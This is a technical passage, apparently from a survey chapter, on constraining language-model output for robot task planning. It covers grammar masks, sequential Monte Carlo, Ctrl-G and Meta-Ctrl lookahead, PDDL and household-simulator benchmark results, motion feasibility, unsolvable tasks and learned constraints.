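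3. **Resample.** The software draws N drafts from the current ones, with repeats, in proportion to their weights. Drafts with high weights get copied, drafts with low weights tend to disappear, and all the new drafts have equal weights.

The software skips the third step while the weights are still fairly even.

In the dishwasher task, the slower check could test the preconditions after each action and the goal at the end. With the probabilities from the earlier tables, the grammar mask gives each draft a 32.3% chance of starting with "open". A draft that starts with "put-in" fails immediately. One that starts with "grab" fails at its next action, or at the end if it stops there, and copies of the "open" drafts replace it. The main risk is that none of the N drafts starts with "open", which has a probability of 0.677^N, or 46% for two drafts and 2% for ten.

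Sequential Monte Carlo thus never calculates the lookahead. The mistake of choosing "grab" shows up one action later, when there are still other drafts to continue from. The method would work less well if a mistake only showed up twenty actions later, because by then all the surviving drafts might be copies that share it.

### PDDL goals and a simulated plan

Loula and colleagues tested the method on PDDL goals from *Planetarium*. Llama 3.1 8B received a description of a small Blocksworld problem and its correct initial state, and had to write only the goal. The original task requires the whole problem file, with up to 100 objects, and was too hard for small models at the time.

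The grammar enforced the syntax of goals in this domain. For the compute-intensive check, a solver computed a plan for the correct problem. After each fact the model wrote, VAL tested whether the goal so far would hold at the end of that plan. This works on unfinished goals because a STRIPS goal is a list of facts joined by "and". If one fact is false at the end of the plan, adding more facts can't make the goal true.

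The scores below are the average share of the total weight that fell on correct goals:

| | 8B model, 10 drafts | 8B model, 50 drafts | 1B model, 10 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6.3% | | 1.2% |
| Grammar mask | 8.6% | | 4.6% |
| Grammar, weights | 8.3% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Grammar, plan check on finished goals | 28.9% | 41.6% | 8.7% |
| Grammar, weights, plan check on finished goals | 25.7% | 39.3% | 7.9% |
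| Grammar, weights, resampling | 40.1% | 59.5% | 5.2% |
| Grammar, weights, resampling, plan check throughout (full method) | 41.9% | 61.1% | 12.5% |

(The number of drafts makes no difference to the first two rows, where each output stands alone.)

The grammar alone added only 2.3 points for the 8B model. Weighting the finished outputs to correct the mask's distortion added nothing, so that distortion wasn't the main problem here. The plan check made a large difference even when it ran only on finished goals. The full method, which runs the check during generation and resamples, did as well with 10 drafts as the check on finished goals did with 50.

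It is puzzling that resampling without a plan check accounts for nearly all of the 8B model's gain, since it used only the grammar. Weighting with and without resampling should approach the same distribution as the number of drafts grows. Instead, the gap between their scores widened, from 40.1% with resampling and 8.3% without at 10 drafts to 59.5% and 6.9% at 50. On the other two tasks with a grammar, writing database queries and designing molecules, the scores stayed within about two points of each other.

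Loula and colleagues don't explain the difference. They note that weighting alone can need an exponentially growing number of drafts when the masked distribution is far from the target, and this may be such a case. There could also be an error in that run. The 1B model's results are closer to the expected pattern, with 5.2% from resampling alone and 12.5% with the plan check added.

The plan check also gives the model help that a real user couldn't provide, because anyone who has a plan for the correct problem already knows the goal. Even with this help, the check can't detect a missing fact, since a goal that lists only half of the required facts still holds at the end of the correct plan. This may be one reason why the best score is only 61.1%.

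In the planner role, the same method wouldn't need the answer, because the domain file is enough to test preconditions after each action and the stated goal is enough to test the final state. The plan check in this experiment took about 11 milliseconds per token, so similar tests should be fast enough to be practical.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, estimate the lookahead before the model commits to a token. Their system, Ctrl-G, has three parts:

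1. A hidden Markov model, trained on text that the language model has written, imitates the language model.
2. A finite automaton describes the constraint, and accepts a text only if it satisfies α.
3. At each step, the software multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the lookahead.

A hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to another state at random and produces a token, and both choices depend only on the current state. This makes the sum over all continuations easy to calculate, though the model produces much worse text than a language model.

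Let L_t(z, s) be the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, when the hidden Markov model is in state z and the automaton in state s after t tokens. The software fills in these values backward from the maximum length n:

L_n(z, s) = 1 if s is an accepting state, otherwise 0

L_t(z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · Σ_v p(v | z′) · L_{t+1}(z′, δ(s, v))

Here v runs over the tokens, and δ(s, v) is the automaton's state after reading v. The chance of success now is the average chance of success one token later. The computation grows with n · m · h², where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of transitions in the automaton, and h is the number of states in the hidden Markov model.

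The lookahead is zero for any token that leaves no way to satisfy the constraint, so the software never enters a dead end. A poor hidden Markov model can only distort the choice among tokens that can still lead to a valid output. The calculation includes the length limit, so the output is also complete when it reaches the limit, which a grammar mask can't ensure.

Ctrl-G becomes an ordinary mask if every lookahead value above zero is replaced by 1. Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a sentence that has to end in "in the park". A mask lets the model write about anything and then attaches the phrase, even if it doesn't fit the text before it. With lookahead, the model wrote about a man and a woman walking, which fitted the ending.

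In the main test of Ctrl-G, a 7-billion-parameter model had to continue stories or fill gaps in them, sometimes with required phrases or a set length. With Ctrl-G, it met these requirements every time, while GPT-4 met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model had 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) later used the same lookahead to steer a model's output during reinforcement learning.

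### Separate automata for format and actions

Ctrl-G's constraints were mostly about words and lengths. For a plan, the automaton must also track the state of the world. A single automaton then becomes too large, because each of its states must record both a position in the JSON text and a state of the world. If the format needs 60 states and the kitchen has six reachable situations, the joint automaton needs up to 360 states, whereas two separate automata need 66 in total.

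In a household with dozens of objects, the difference decides whether the method can run at all. Yidou-Weng and colleagues give these figures for a median task in VirtualHome:

| | One joint automaton | Two automata |
|---|---|---|
| States | 350 million | 57,000 |
| Operations | 1,720 trillion | 922 billion |
| Memory for the lookahead | 107 TB | 1.6 GB |

Meta-Ctrl, the system from Yidou-Weng and colleagues, uses two components. The first reads tokens and enforces the JSON format, the names and the types of arguments. The second reads whole actions such as "open(dishwasher)", which they call meta-tokens, and enforces preconditions and the goal. A parser connects the two by turning each finished piece of JSON into one action.

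The lookahead then splits into three parts. Write a₁ … a_k for the actions already finished and a for the action that the model is currently writing:

P(α | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) · P(format | x, a) · P(preconditions and goal | a₁ … a_k, a)

The first part is the probability that the current text will become the action a. If the model has written only "grab" and there are two plates, the text could still refer to either one. The second part is the probability that the format will be correct, and the third is the probability that a plan including a will satisfy the preconditions and reach the goal. The third part depends only on the actions, not their wording, so the software can calculate it over about eight actions per plan instead of 43 tokens.

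This split is exact only if each sequence of actions corresponds to one sequence of tokens. If the grammar allowed the same plan with or without spaces, the language model might tend to continue differently after each version, and the text would contain information about the later actions that the list of actions lacks. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prevent this by permitting only one layout and one standard way to split names into tokens. The lookahead values are still estimates because they come from hidden Markov models.

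### Why "grab" drops out

The dishwasher task is small enough to calculate the third part by hand. Suppose the action model considers the three actions equally likely at every step, the plan ends as soon as the goal holds, and it may contain at most three actions. Working backward from the goal gives:

| State | Actions still needed | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Plate inside | none | 1 |
| Holding plate, door open | put-in | 1/3 |
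| Hand empty, door open | grab, put-in | 1/9 |
| Holding plate, door closed | no way to finish | 0 |

For the first action, "grab" gets 0.60 × 0 = 0 and "open" gets 0.30 × 1/9 ≈ 0.033. Every other token has a lookahead of zero, so "open" has a final probability of 1. An action mask would have allowed "grab", and the model would usually have chosen it.

In this kitchen, only whether the lookahead is zero matters. A reachability mask, which blocks every action after which the goal is unreachable, would lead to the same choice. It is stricter than an action mask.

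The size starts to matter if the robot gets a fourth action, "put-down", which frees its hand. "Grab" is then no longer a dead end, because the robot can put the plate down, open the door and grab the plate again. If the four actions are equally likely and a plan can have at most five actions, the robot can finish in only one way after "grab", which takes four more actions. After "open", it can finish in two ways, one taking two more actions and the other taking four.

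| First action | Model | Lookahead | With a reachability mask | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grab | 0.60 | 1/256 | 0.667 | 0.105 |
| open | 0.30 | 17/256 | 0.333 | 0.895 |

The reachability mask allows both actions, and the language model gives the detour a higher probability. The lookahead ranks "open" higher instead. Its action model contains no information about kitchens, but a shorter route to the goal is more likely to come up by chance.

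### What each part of Meta-Ctrl contributes

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Meta-Ctrl on four sets of tasks from *Embodied Agent Interface*, which gives the model an instruction and a list of objects with their states and relations. Two sets use VirtualHome and two use BEHAVIOR, another household simulator. In each simulator, the model writes a sequence of either actions or subgoals, such as "the light is plugged in". The prompt includes the goal in symbolic form, so the software can build it into the automaton without interpreting the user's request.

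All the rows with a model use Llama 3 8B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks whose goal the plan reached, and the second is the percentage of plans that ran to the end:

| | VirtualHome actions | VirtualHome subgoals | BEHAVIOR actions | BEHAVIOR subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no constraint | 21.3 / 23.6 | 48.8 / 58.0 | 10 / 16 | 22 / 29 |
| Model, syntax mask | 1.4 / 97.3 | 0.0 / 96.0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 31 |
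| Search over the automaton, no model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 72.5 / 79.0 | 31 / 77 | 52 / 64 |
| Model, reachability mask | 81.7 / 87.5 | 88.7 / 92.6 | 33 / 85 | 38 / 51 |
| Model, uniform lookahead | 90.7 / 97.7 | 88.4 / 93.2 | 36 / 89 | 41 / 59 |
| Model, trained lookahead | 90.4 / 97.7 | 89.9 / 93.5 | 34 / 89 | 36 / 66 |

The last four rows use the same automata. "Uniform" means that the hidden Markov model for actions is untrained and treats everything as equally likely, as in the kitchen example.

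Most of the gain in success rate came from the automaton's reachability mask, which raised it from 21.3% to 81.7% on VirtualHome actions. Lookahead added another nine points and raised the share of plans that ran from 87.5% to 97.7%. Plans had to satisfy the same encoded rules with or without lookahead, so the extra failures without it probably came from actions that the automaton allowed but the simulator rejected, which a model has fewer chances to choose when it takes fewer detours.

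On VirtualHome subgoals, lookahead made almost no difference. Yidou-Weng and colleagues explain that the automaton leaves little choice there.

Training the lookahead hardly helped either, because the language model almost never writes some actions that these tasks require. In about 100 million tokens of sampled text, "sleep" and "plug in" didn't occur once. A hidden Markov model that imitates the language model accurately therefore gives such actions a very low probability, and the lookahead penalizes steps the tasks need. The uniform version doesn't have this bias.

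The method needs no training, so it is easy to move to another language model. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B each required changing fewer than 100 lines of code. With uniform lookahead, Qwen3-8B rose from 50.8% to 90.7% on VirtualHome actions, and Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 89.4%. The three models started almost 30 points apart and finished within 1.3 points of each other, which again suggests that the automaton largely determines the result. Without constraints, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.9% of these tasks.

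The row without a model supplies the test that the action-mask studies in the last section lacked. It uses breadth-first search to look for the shortest sequence of actions that the automaton accepts. On VirtualHome actions, this search alone solved 83.8% of tasks, more than the model with a reachability mask. The model with uniform lookahead beat the search by 6.9 points on actions and by about 16 points on subgoals.

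Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that the model avoided object choices that no person would make, which is some evidence that a language model can supply preferences that nobody wrote into the rules. However, on BEHAVIOR subgoals, search without a model scored 52%, while the versions with a model scored at most 41%. The gap is uncertain because the set had only 100 tasks, but it doesn't support the view that the model always helps.

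On BEHAVIOR actions, lookahead raised the share of executable plans from 16% to 89%, but only about a third of the plans reached the goal. BEHAVIOR's prompts contain much less information about what each object can do, so the automaton covers less of the task.

### Why the syntax mask failed

With only a syntax mask, success on VirtualHome actions fell from 21.3% to 1.4%, while the share of plans that ran rose to 97.3%. The model wrote very short plans that were easy to carry out and achieved nothing. In one subgoal task, it had to turn on a light. With the syntax mask, its only subgoal was for the character to be next to the light, which was already true. With lookahead, its subgoals were for the light to be plugged in and then on.

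A syntax mask allows the closing bracket after the first action, because a one-action plan is valid JSON. Lookahead blocks that bracket until the goal holds. But being able to stop early doesn't explain why the model did so much better with no mask, because it could have stopped early then too.

The result seems to contradict the theorem that masking can't make a correct, permitted answer less likely. Nguyen and colleagues prove the theorem for random sampling, whereas Yidou-Weng and colleagues always took the most probable token. This difference alone doesn't invalidate the theorem's conclusion, because masking also leaves a plan that the grammar permits unchanged when the most probable token is always taken.

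The error counts in the Meta-Ctrl appendix point to the grammar. Without a mask, 22.3% of the plans had errors in their format, names or arguments. If the grammar had permitted all the other plans, the mask could have changed at most 22.3% of the total. Yet the share of plans that ran went up by 73.7 percentage points, so the mask must have changed at least that many. At least half of all the plans must therefore have passed the benchmark's own format checks and still been forbidden by the grammar. (This assumes that both runs used the same prompt and always took the most probable token.)

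The theorem treats the correct answer as a single sequence of tokens and assumes that the grammar admits it. This assumption fails because the same plan can be written in many ways, but the grammar for VirtualHome permits only one JSON layout and one way of splitting names into tokens. The grammar also leaves out some actions that the benchmark accepts. If the model normally writes a correct plan in another layout, the mask removes that version and keeps one that the model would hardly ever have written, so keeping it doesn't help much.

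Here is how this could lead to short plans, with invented probabilities for the token after the first action:

| Next token | Model | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| comma and line break | 0.90 | 0 |
| closing bracket | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| comma and space | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The model would normally continue the plan here, but the grammar forbids the token it usually uses to do so. Of the two tokens that remain, the closing bracket is slightly more likely, so software that always takes the most probable token will choose it. With random sampling, the plan would continue in 40% of cases. Yidou-Weng and colleagues didn't test a less restrictive grammar, so it's unclear which restriction caused the problem.

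Full Meta-Ctrl uses the same narrow grammar without this problem. Its lookahead blocks the closing bracket until the plan is complete, so the model has to use the permitted comma.

The syntax mask didn't have this effect on BEHAVIOR, which has its own grammar. Success there changed by no more than three points in either direction. It therefore makes sense to test a grammar on a sample of the model's unmasked outputs before using it. If the grammar rejects outputs that the application would have accepted, it is too narrow for that model.

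### Watch-And-Help

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also used Watch-And-Help, a set of 100 household tasks with a stricter simulator. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

| | Whole task achieved | Subgoals achieved | Plan runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 2.2% | 1% |
| Syntax mask | 0% | 3.7% | 1% |
| Meta-Ctrl | 47% | 70.5% | 100% |

Plans generated without the mask already had mostly correct syntax, so the mask had little to correct. Nearly all the improvement came from enforcing preconditions and goals. With Meta-Ctrl, every plan ran, but fewer than half achieved the whole task.

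That is surprising for a method that accepts a plan only when the goal holds. The guarantee covers only what is in the automaton, so one likely reason is that the automaton leaves out some goals and accepts the plan once the others hold.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare the 70.5% with earlier results of 34.2% for GPT-4 and 62.0% for STEP, which can react to what happens while the plan runs. They present these as rough context because the earlier systems used other language models and simulators. Some also worked from instructions in ordinary language, while Meta-Ctrl received the goal in symbolic form. The comparison with the same model without the constraint is much more reliable.

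### What lookahead requires

Meta-Ctrl generates each plan in a single pass. It took 20.6 milliseconds per token, compared with 20.9 for the same model without constraints, but it also needed about three seconds per task to build the automata. The tree search that Albinhassan and colleagues use can need many attempts to find a plan that reaches the goal.

The drawback of this kind of lookahead is that it must cover every state the plan might reach, whereas a search covers only the states it tries. It also needs a maximum plan length. The limit in these experiments was 40 actions, and only one of the 880 tasks from Embodied Agent Interface needed a longer plan. A finite automaton can't represent rules that involve unlimited quantities, such as arbitrary arithmetic on fuel or weight.

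Sequential Monte Carlo has neither restriction, because it needs only a program that can check an unfinished output. It can use an existing simulator or VAL without modification. But it doesn't guarantee a valid plan, since all the drafts may fail, and it takes extra compute to generate several drafts each time.

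## When the symbolic model does not match the world

Action masks and lookahead guarantee that a plan works in the symbolic model, the software's own description of the task. For the plan to work in a real kitchen too, four things have to be right:

| What has to be right | A failure in the dishwasher task |
|---|---|
| The action model | The door has a child lock, but "open" has no precondition about it |
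| The initial state | The file says the hand is empty, but the robot is still holding a sponge |
| The goal | The user meant the dirty plate, but the goal names the clean one |
| The choice of predicates | The rack is full, and no predicate describes free space |

The induction used for action masks also applies to the kitchen. Suppose the real state matches the model's state before each action, the action succeeds whenever its listed preconditions hold, and it makes exactly the changes listed in the file. Then the two states still match after the action, and the same reasoning applies to each later action until the plan ends. The states only need to match on the facts that the plan depends on, so a mistake about the toaster does no harm if the plan doesn't depend on it.

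If the symbolic model omits a precondition, the guarantee no longer holds, because the mask permits an action that fails. An unnecessary precondition doesn't affect the guarantee, but it blocks plans that would have worked.

### Rules that the prompt leaves out

Meta-Ctrl, the lookahead system from the last section, builds its automata mainly from the prompt. Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured what share of the preconditions in the benchmarks' reference plans appear in the prompt. VirtualHome's prompts contained 82% of them, because each prompt has about 11 tags describing objects, such as "grabbable" or "can open". BEHAVIOR's prompts have no such tags and contained only 24%.

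For BEHAVIOR, they filled the gaps from the benchmark's public catalogue of object types, which records what a robot can open, switch on or soak. They also added a few general rules, such as that buckets and baskets have no lid, so the robot doesn't have to open them. BEHAVIOR's reference plans include opening buckets and baskets, although the rule is sensible in a real house. The rules rejected 17 of the 100 reference plans, each because of a single action. The rules were also incomplete, since only 43 of the 148 kinds of object in the reference plans received a class with any information about what the robot can do with them.

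When Meta-Ctrl's automaton leaves no way to complete a task, the system falls back to the syntax mask. The resulting plan looks like any other, but nothing guarantees that its actions' preconditions hold or that it reaches the goal. An application should therefore record which mode produced each plan.

On BEHAVIOR, better constraints mostly made plans more likely to run to the end, with less effect on whether they reached the goal. With the open model gpt-oss-20B, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of action plans that ran to the end from 51% to 90%, while the share that reached the goal stayed at 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the goal in 84% of these tasks without constraints, probably because it encodes more information about household objects than the small models or the automaton.

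### A planner with the full domain file

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also gave the benchmarks' own PDDL domain files to Fast Downward, a classical planner. These files describe every action in full, so they contain more information than Meta-Ctrl's automata. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks in which the plan reached the goal, and the second is the percentage of plans that ran to the end:

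| | VirtualHome actions | BEHAVIOR actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, full PDDL domain | 47.2 / 84.6 | 13 / 37 |
| Breadth-first search, Meta-Ctrl's automaton | 83.8 / 93.1 | 31 / 77 |
| Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl | 90.4 / 97.7 | 34 / 89 |

Fast Downward found a plan for nearly every problem. Yidou-Weng and colleagues explain that many of these plans were wrong because the domain file, or the way it expresses goals, differs from the simulator that scores the plans. In VirtualHome, most of the plans ran but many missed the goal, which suggests the mismatch is in how goals are expressed. Some VirtualHome tasks require the character to perform certain actions in a certain order, but an ordinary PDDL goal only lists facts that must hold at the end. In BEHAVIOR, most of the plans didn't run, so the action rules are the more likely cause.

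The result is weak evidence about how planners compare with language models. The first two rows both use search without a language model, so most of the difference between them must come from the descriptions. Yidou-Weng and colleagues designed their automata to fit the simulator, for instance by leaving out actions that it can't execute. Correcting the PDDL files in the same way might give Fast Downward similar results.

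They also argue that a set of constraints works better than a complete world model when knowledge is missing. These numbers are consistent with that but don't separate missing knowledge from wrong knowledge. The frontier models that Corrêa and colleagues tested received correct PDDL files, so their high scores don't show how well they would handle faulty ones.

### Wrong starting states and wrong goals

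A benchmark can supply a correct initial state, but a robot has to infer it from its cameras. While exploring a home, the household agent from Albinhassan and colleagues records an object's location only after it has seen the object from several viewpoints or successfully interacted with it, for example by briefly picking it up.

Averaged over the three model sizes, 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because this picture of the scene was wrong or incomplete. These were all the failures in VirtualHome. In ALFWorld, another 1.0% of tasks failed even though the agent had a usable picture. In these cases, the agent typically overlooked something small, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop, or ran out of steps before searching the right place.

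The agent carries out its finished plan without checking the scene again, so it can't correct an error partway through. Checking a new image after every action doesn't solve the problem by itself. When the 27B model chose each action directly from the latest image, it completed 62.5% of VirtualHome tasks and 26.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 99.0% and 95.5% for the full agent. At least one action failed in about three quarters of its ALFWorld attempts, and it completed only a quarter of those tasks.

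The robot trial mentioned in the first section shows where failures occur once Meta-Ctrl has produced a valid plan. For each task, the table counts how many of the 20 runs got past each stage:

| Task | Valid plan | Perception succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a donut in a canister | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Pick up a block from under another object | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Stack dishes by size | 20 | 20 | 17 |

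Of the nine failures, four came from perception and five from grasping or moving the objects. Without constraints, Llama 3 8B wrote only three valid plans in 60 runs, and the robot completed two tasks. Better plans accounted for most of the improvement, but even with perfect plans the overall success rate was 85%. All three tasks involved only picking things up and putting them down. The robot also opened doors and containers in demonstrations, but Yidou-Weng and colleagues didn't measure how often that worked.

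Meta-Ctrl's guarantee applies to the state the robot believes it is in. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest tracking several possible states and their probabilities instead. Changing the mask is not enough to do this, because sometimes no fixed plan works in every possible state. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the dishwasher is open. The plan "open, grab, put-in" fails if the door is already open, because "open" requires a closed door, and "grab, put-in" fails if the door is closed. The robot needs an action for checking the door and a plan that branches on the result, which a plain list of actions can't express.

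Neither study tests the third condition, a correct goal, because both systems took their goals in symbolic form from the benchmark or the test set-up. One of Meta-Ctrl's demonstrations shows why this condition matters. The task was to take tools out of their boxes and put them on shelves, but Llama 3 8B on its own planned to put the boxes on the shelves. When the goal was built into the automaton, the model chose the tools. If a language model had written the goal and made the same mistake, the automaton would have enforced the wrong goal.

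### Reach, collisions and grasps

In the dishwasher domain, the robot can load any plate it is holding if the door is open. In a real kitchen, the arm also has to reach the rack without hitting the door, and the plate has to fit between the others. These conditions depend on shapes, positions and joint angles, which are awkward to write as true-or-false facts.

Task-and-motion planning combines a search for actions with a search for movements. The survey *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (2020) uses the term "plan skeleton" for a sequence of actions whose physical details are undecided. For "open, grab, put-in", these details include how the hand holds the plate, where the arm is at each moment, which path it takes and where the plate ends up. The planner looks for values that satisfy all the constraints together, because the grasp it chooses for "grab" also has to work for "put-in".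 A hand that holds the plate by its lower edge may pick it up easily but be unable to lower it into the rack.

*Combined Task and Motion Planning Via Sketch Decompositions* (2024) uses a series of checks for each action:

1. Is the target within the arm's workspace?
2. Do any joint angles put the gripper at the target without a collision? (Calculating these is called inverse kinematics.)
3. Is there a collision-free path from the arm's current position?

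Checking for suitable joint angles first saves time, because without them no path can be found and the path search would run until it timed out. The path search tries random movements and will eventually find a path if there is one, but a timeout doesn't prove that none exists. A robot may reject a feasible action because it stopped searching too soon.

When no movement works, the planner needs another plan skeleton. *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling* (2025) uses a PDDL planner to produce several plans in advance and combines them into a graph. If an action turns out to be physically impossible, the search can follow another branch without running the symbolic planner again. LLM³ instead returns the failed movement to the language model and prompts it for a revised plan, according to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*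 (2025).

An action mask could also use such failures. If the motion planner finds that a chair blocks the dishwasher door, the software could add a "blocked" fact and forbid "open" until the robot has moved the chair. This works only if the domain file has a suitable predicate and an action for moving chairs.

It is hard to say whether symbolic or physical errors cause more failures, because the tests are small. *Lang2Manip* (2025), which connects a language model to a motion planner, completed 17 of 20 trials. It attributes most of the three failures to grasps the arm couldn't reach or positions the model got wrong, but also concludes that symbolic errors dominate.

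### Feasibility as a score

Some earlier robot systems treated feasibility as a matter of degree. SayCan, from 2022, multiplies the language model's probability for each skill by a learned estimate of whether the robot can carry it out now:

score(a) = p(a | x) · f(a, s)

Here f is the estimated chance that action a succeeds in the current situation s. The robot performs the action with the highest score. Grounded decoding applies the same idea to tokens as the model generates them.

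Unlike an action mask, a learned estimate can reflect physical details that nobody wrote down. If the robot has practised on sticky doors, its estimate f for opening a jammed dishwasher may be low, whereas a mask would allow "open" because the door is closed and the hand is empty. Mistakes in the estimate also do less damage, because a high probability from the language model can outweigh an estimate that is too low, while a rule that wrongly forbids an action removes it completely.

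But a low score doesn't rule out an action. Suppose the model again prefers "grab" to "open" by 0.60 to 0.30, and their feasibility estimates at the start are 0.95 and 0.90. "Grab" wins with 0.57 against 0.27. The robot's hand is now full and the door is still shut. Suppose the model then gives "put-in" 0.90 and "open" 0.10, and both have a feasibility of only 0.05. "Put-in" still has the highest score, so the robot pushes the plate against the door. The feasibility estimate covers only the next action, so the estimate for "grab" didn't reflect that it led to a dead end.

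Among the rough comparisons that Yidou-Weng and colleagues give for Watch-And-Help, SayCan achieved 2.1% of the subgoals and Meta-Ctrl 70.5%.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) extends the score to whole sequences. In one of its methods, the language model writes complete plans and their geometry is checked afterwards. This fails when there are many possible plans and few are physically feasible. The other method checks each skill as the plan grows, picks the skill with the highest product of the two scores, and predicts the state that follows. This second method reliably found feasible plans across the study's tasks. A robot could use a mask for rules that are certain and the scores for everything else.

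### Tasks that have no plan

Suppose the user wants the plate inside the dishwasher and the door closed at the end. The robot has no action for closing the door, so it can't achieve this goal. An action mask still allows "open", "grab" and "put-in", because each action applies in turn. If the schema accepts only a list with at least one action, the model has to write a plan that can't work.

The theorem that masking can't make a correct answer less likely doesn't help here, since it requires the grammar to allow that answer. An empty list isn't a good way to report an impossible task either, because it is also the correct plan when the goal already holds. It is clearer to add a separate field, again with the reasoning first:

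```
{"reasoning": "The robot has no action for closing the door.",
 "solvable": false,
 "plan": []}
```

Tests outside planning show both the value and the limits of such a field. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked models how people had reacted to a social media post when the input contained no replies. The table gives the share of outputs that invented a reaction:

| | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON without one |
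|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The missing option explains why GPT-5.5 invented reactions. The format wasn't the main cause for the open models, which mostly invented reactions in prose too. Claude Opus 4.8 usually avoided inventing anything by refusing to fill in the form. Usman requested JSON in these tests but did not enforce it with a mask, which would have made that refusal impossible.

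Usman then ran five open models under a mask that allowed the option. In about 200 outputs, the models never used it for the general mood, the main themes or the sample reaction. They used it 12 times in a less important field, which shows they were able to write it.

In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer's call with no transcript. It invented a mood in all 20 cases because it had to choose one from a fixed list. It wrote that no quote was available in the field for the customer's words, which accepted open text. A plan schema consists almost entirely of fixed lists, so a model has nowhere to mark an action as uncertain.

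Models also have to recognise when a task is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions, all now old, on tasks they had made unsolvable with small changes, such as removing the only truck in a city. The models rarely recognised that these tasks were impossible, although they had the option to answer "UNSOLVABLE". More than half of the correct "UNSOLVABLE" answers from models that planned in advance came from one task, in which the robot's grippers could never pick anything up. Only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks wrongly claimed that there was no plan, so the models weren't guessing.

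Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested newer models on 400 impossible tasks for software agents. They made these by taking tasks that had a solution and adding a contradiction, withholding information, removing a tool or making an image inaccessible. The figures are the share of tasks that the model correctly refused:

| | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible image |
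|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

Contradictions were the easiest to notice, probably because the request itself contains them. When a tool was missing, a case that resembles the dishwasher door the robot can't close, the four models refused 16% to 75% of the time. These agents planned with tools rather than PDDL actions, and neither this study nor the one by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a masked plan schema, so it isn't known how often a planner would use a "solvable" field under a mask.

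Software can check whether a plan exists without relying on the language model. In a small domain, a solver can search every reachable state and prove that none satisfies the goal. Meta-Ctrl's lookahead also shows, before the model generates its first token, whether any plan of up to 40 actions satisfies the rules. If none does, the system could report this instead of falling back to syntax. But the 17 rejected reference plans show that the rules may be wrong even when the task is solvable. The system should therefore report that no plan exists under these rules, and ideally name the rule that blocks it.

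Neither method can detect that an object listed in the initial state is missing from the world. *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the robot look for what the task requires before it commits to a plan. The system then goes ahead, looks further or stops, depending on what it finds. In tests, it stopped appropriately when a required object was absent.

### Learning the rules from examples

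Writing the rules by hand takes expertise, so some researchers have tried to learn them. Albinhassan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Enforcing Context-Sensitive Control for LLMs*, start with an ordinary grammar and find the additional conditions in four steps:

1. The model writes many outputs under the grammar mask, at different levels of randomness.
2. A checking program, the oracle, labels each output as valid or invalid.
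3. A logic-based learner looks for conditions that accept all the valid examples and reject all the invalid ones.
4. The software adds these conditions to the mask, and the model writes new outputs without the oracle.

A test of learned constraints used two artificial languages. In one, every text has to contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. In the other, only the a's and b's have to match. Llama 1B wrote valid texts 20.0% and 6.7% of the time without constraints, and 100% of the time with the learned ones. The learned rules were identical to the handwritten ones.

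Both languages have very simple rules, and Albinhassan and colleagues leave planning to future work. They also can't guarantee that the sampled outputs reveal every rule. In the dishwasher task, suppose the learner sees that "open, grab, put-in" works and "grab, open, put-in" fails. This could mean that the robot needs an empty hand to open the door, or that every plan has to start with "open". The second rule would wrongly block "grab, put-in" when the door is already open. The learner needs an example with an open door to distinguish the two rules, and the model may never produce one.

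The oracle is another difficulty. If it is a simulator or VAL, somebody has already written the rules, though perhaps in a form that a mask can't use directly. If it is the real kitchen, every label requires a trial with the robot, and some failed trials will break plates.

With learned rules, the mask still guarantees that every output obeys the rules, but testing can only estimate whether the rules are correct. If 300 randomly chosen plans all work, the true failure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. The model should generate the test plans with the learned mask on, because the mask changes which plans it writes. The plans should also cover the kitchens and tasks the robot will encounter. This test can't reveal working plans that the rules block, but running known good plans through the mask can, as Yidou-Weng and colleagues did with BEHAVIOR's reference plans.
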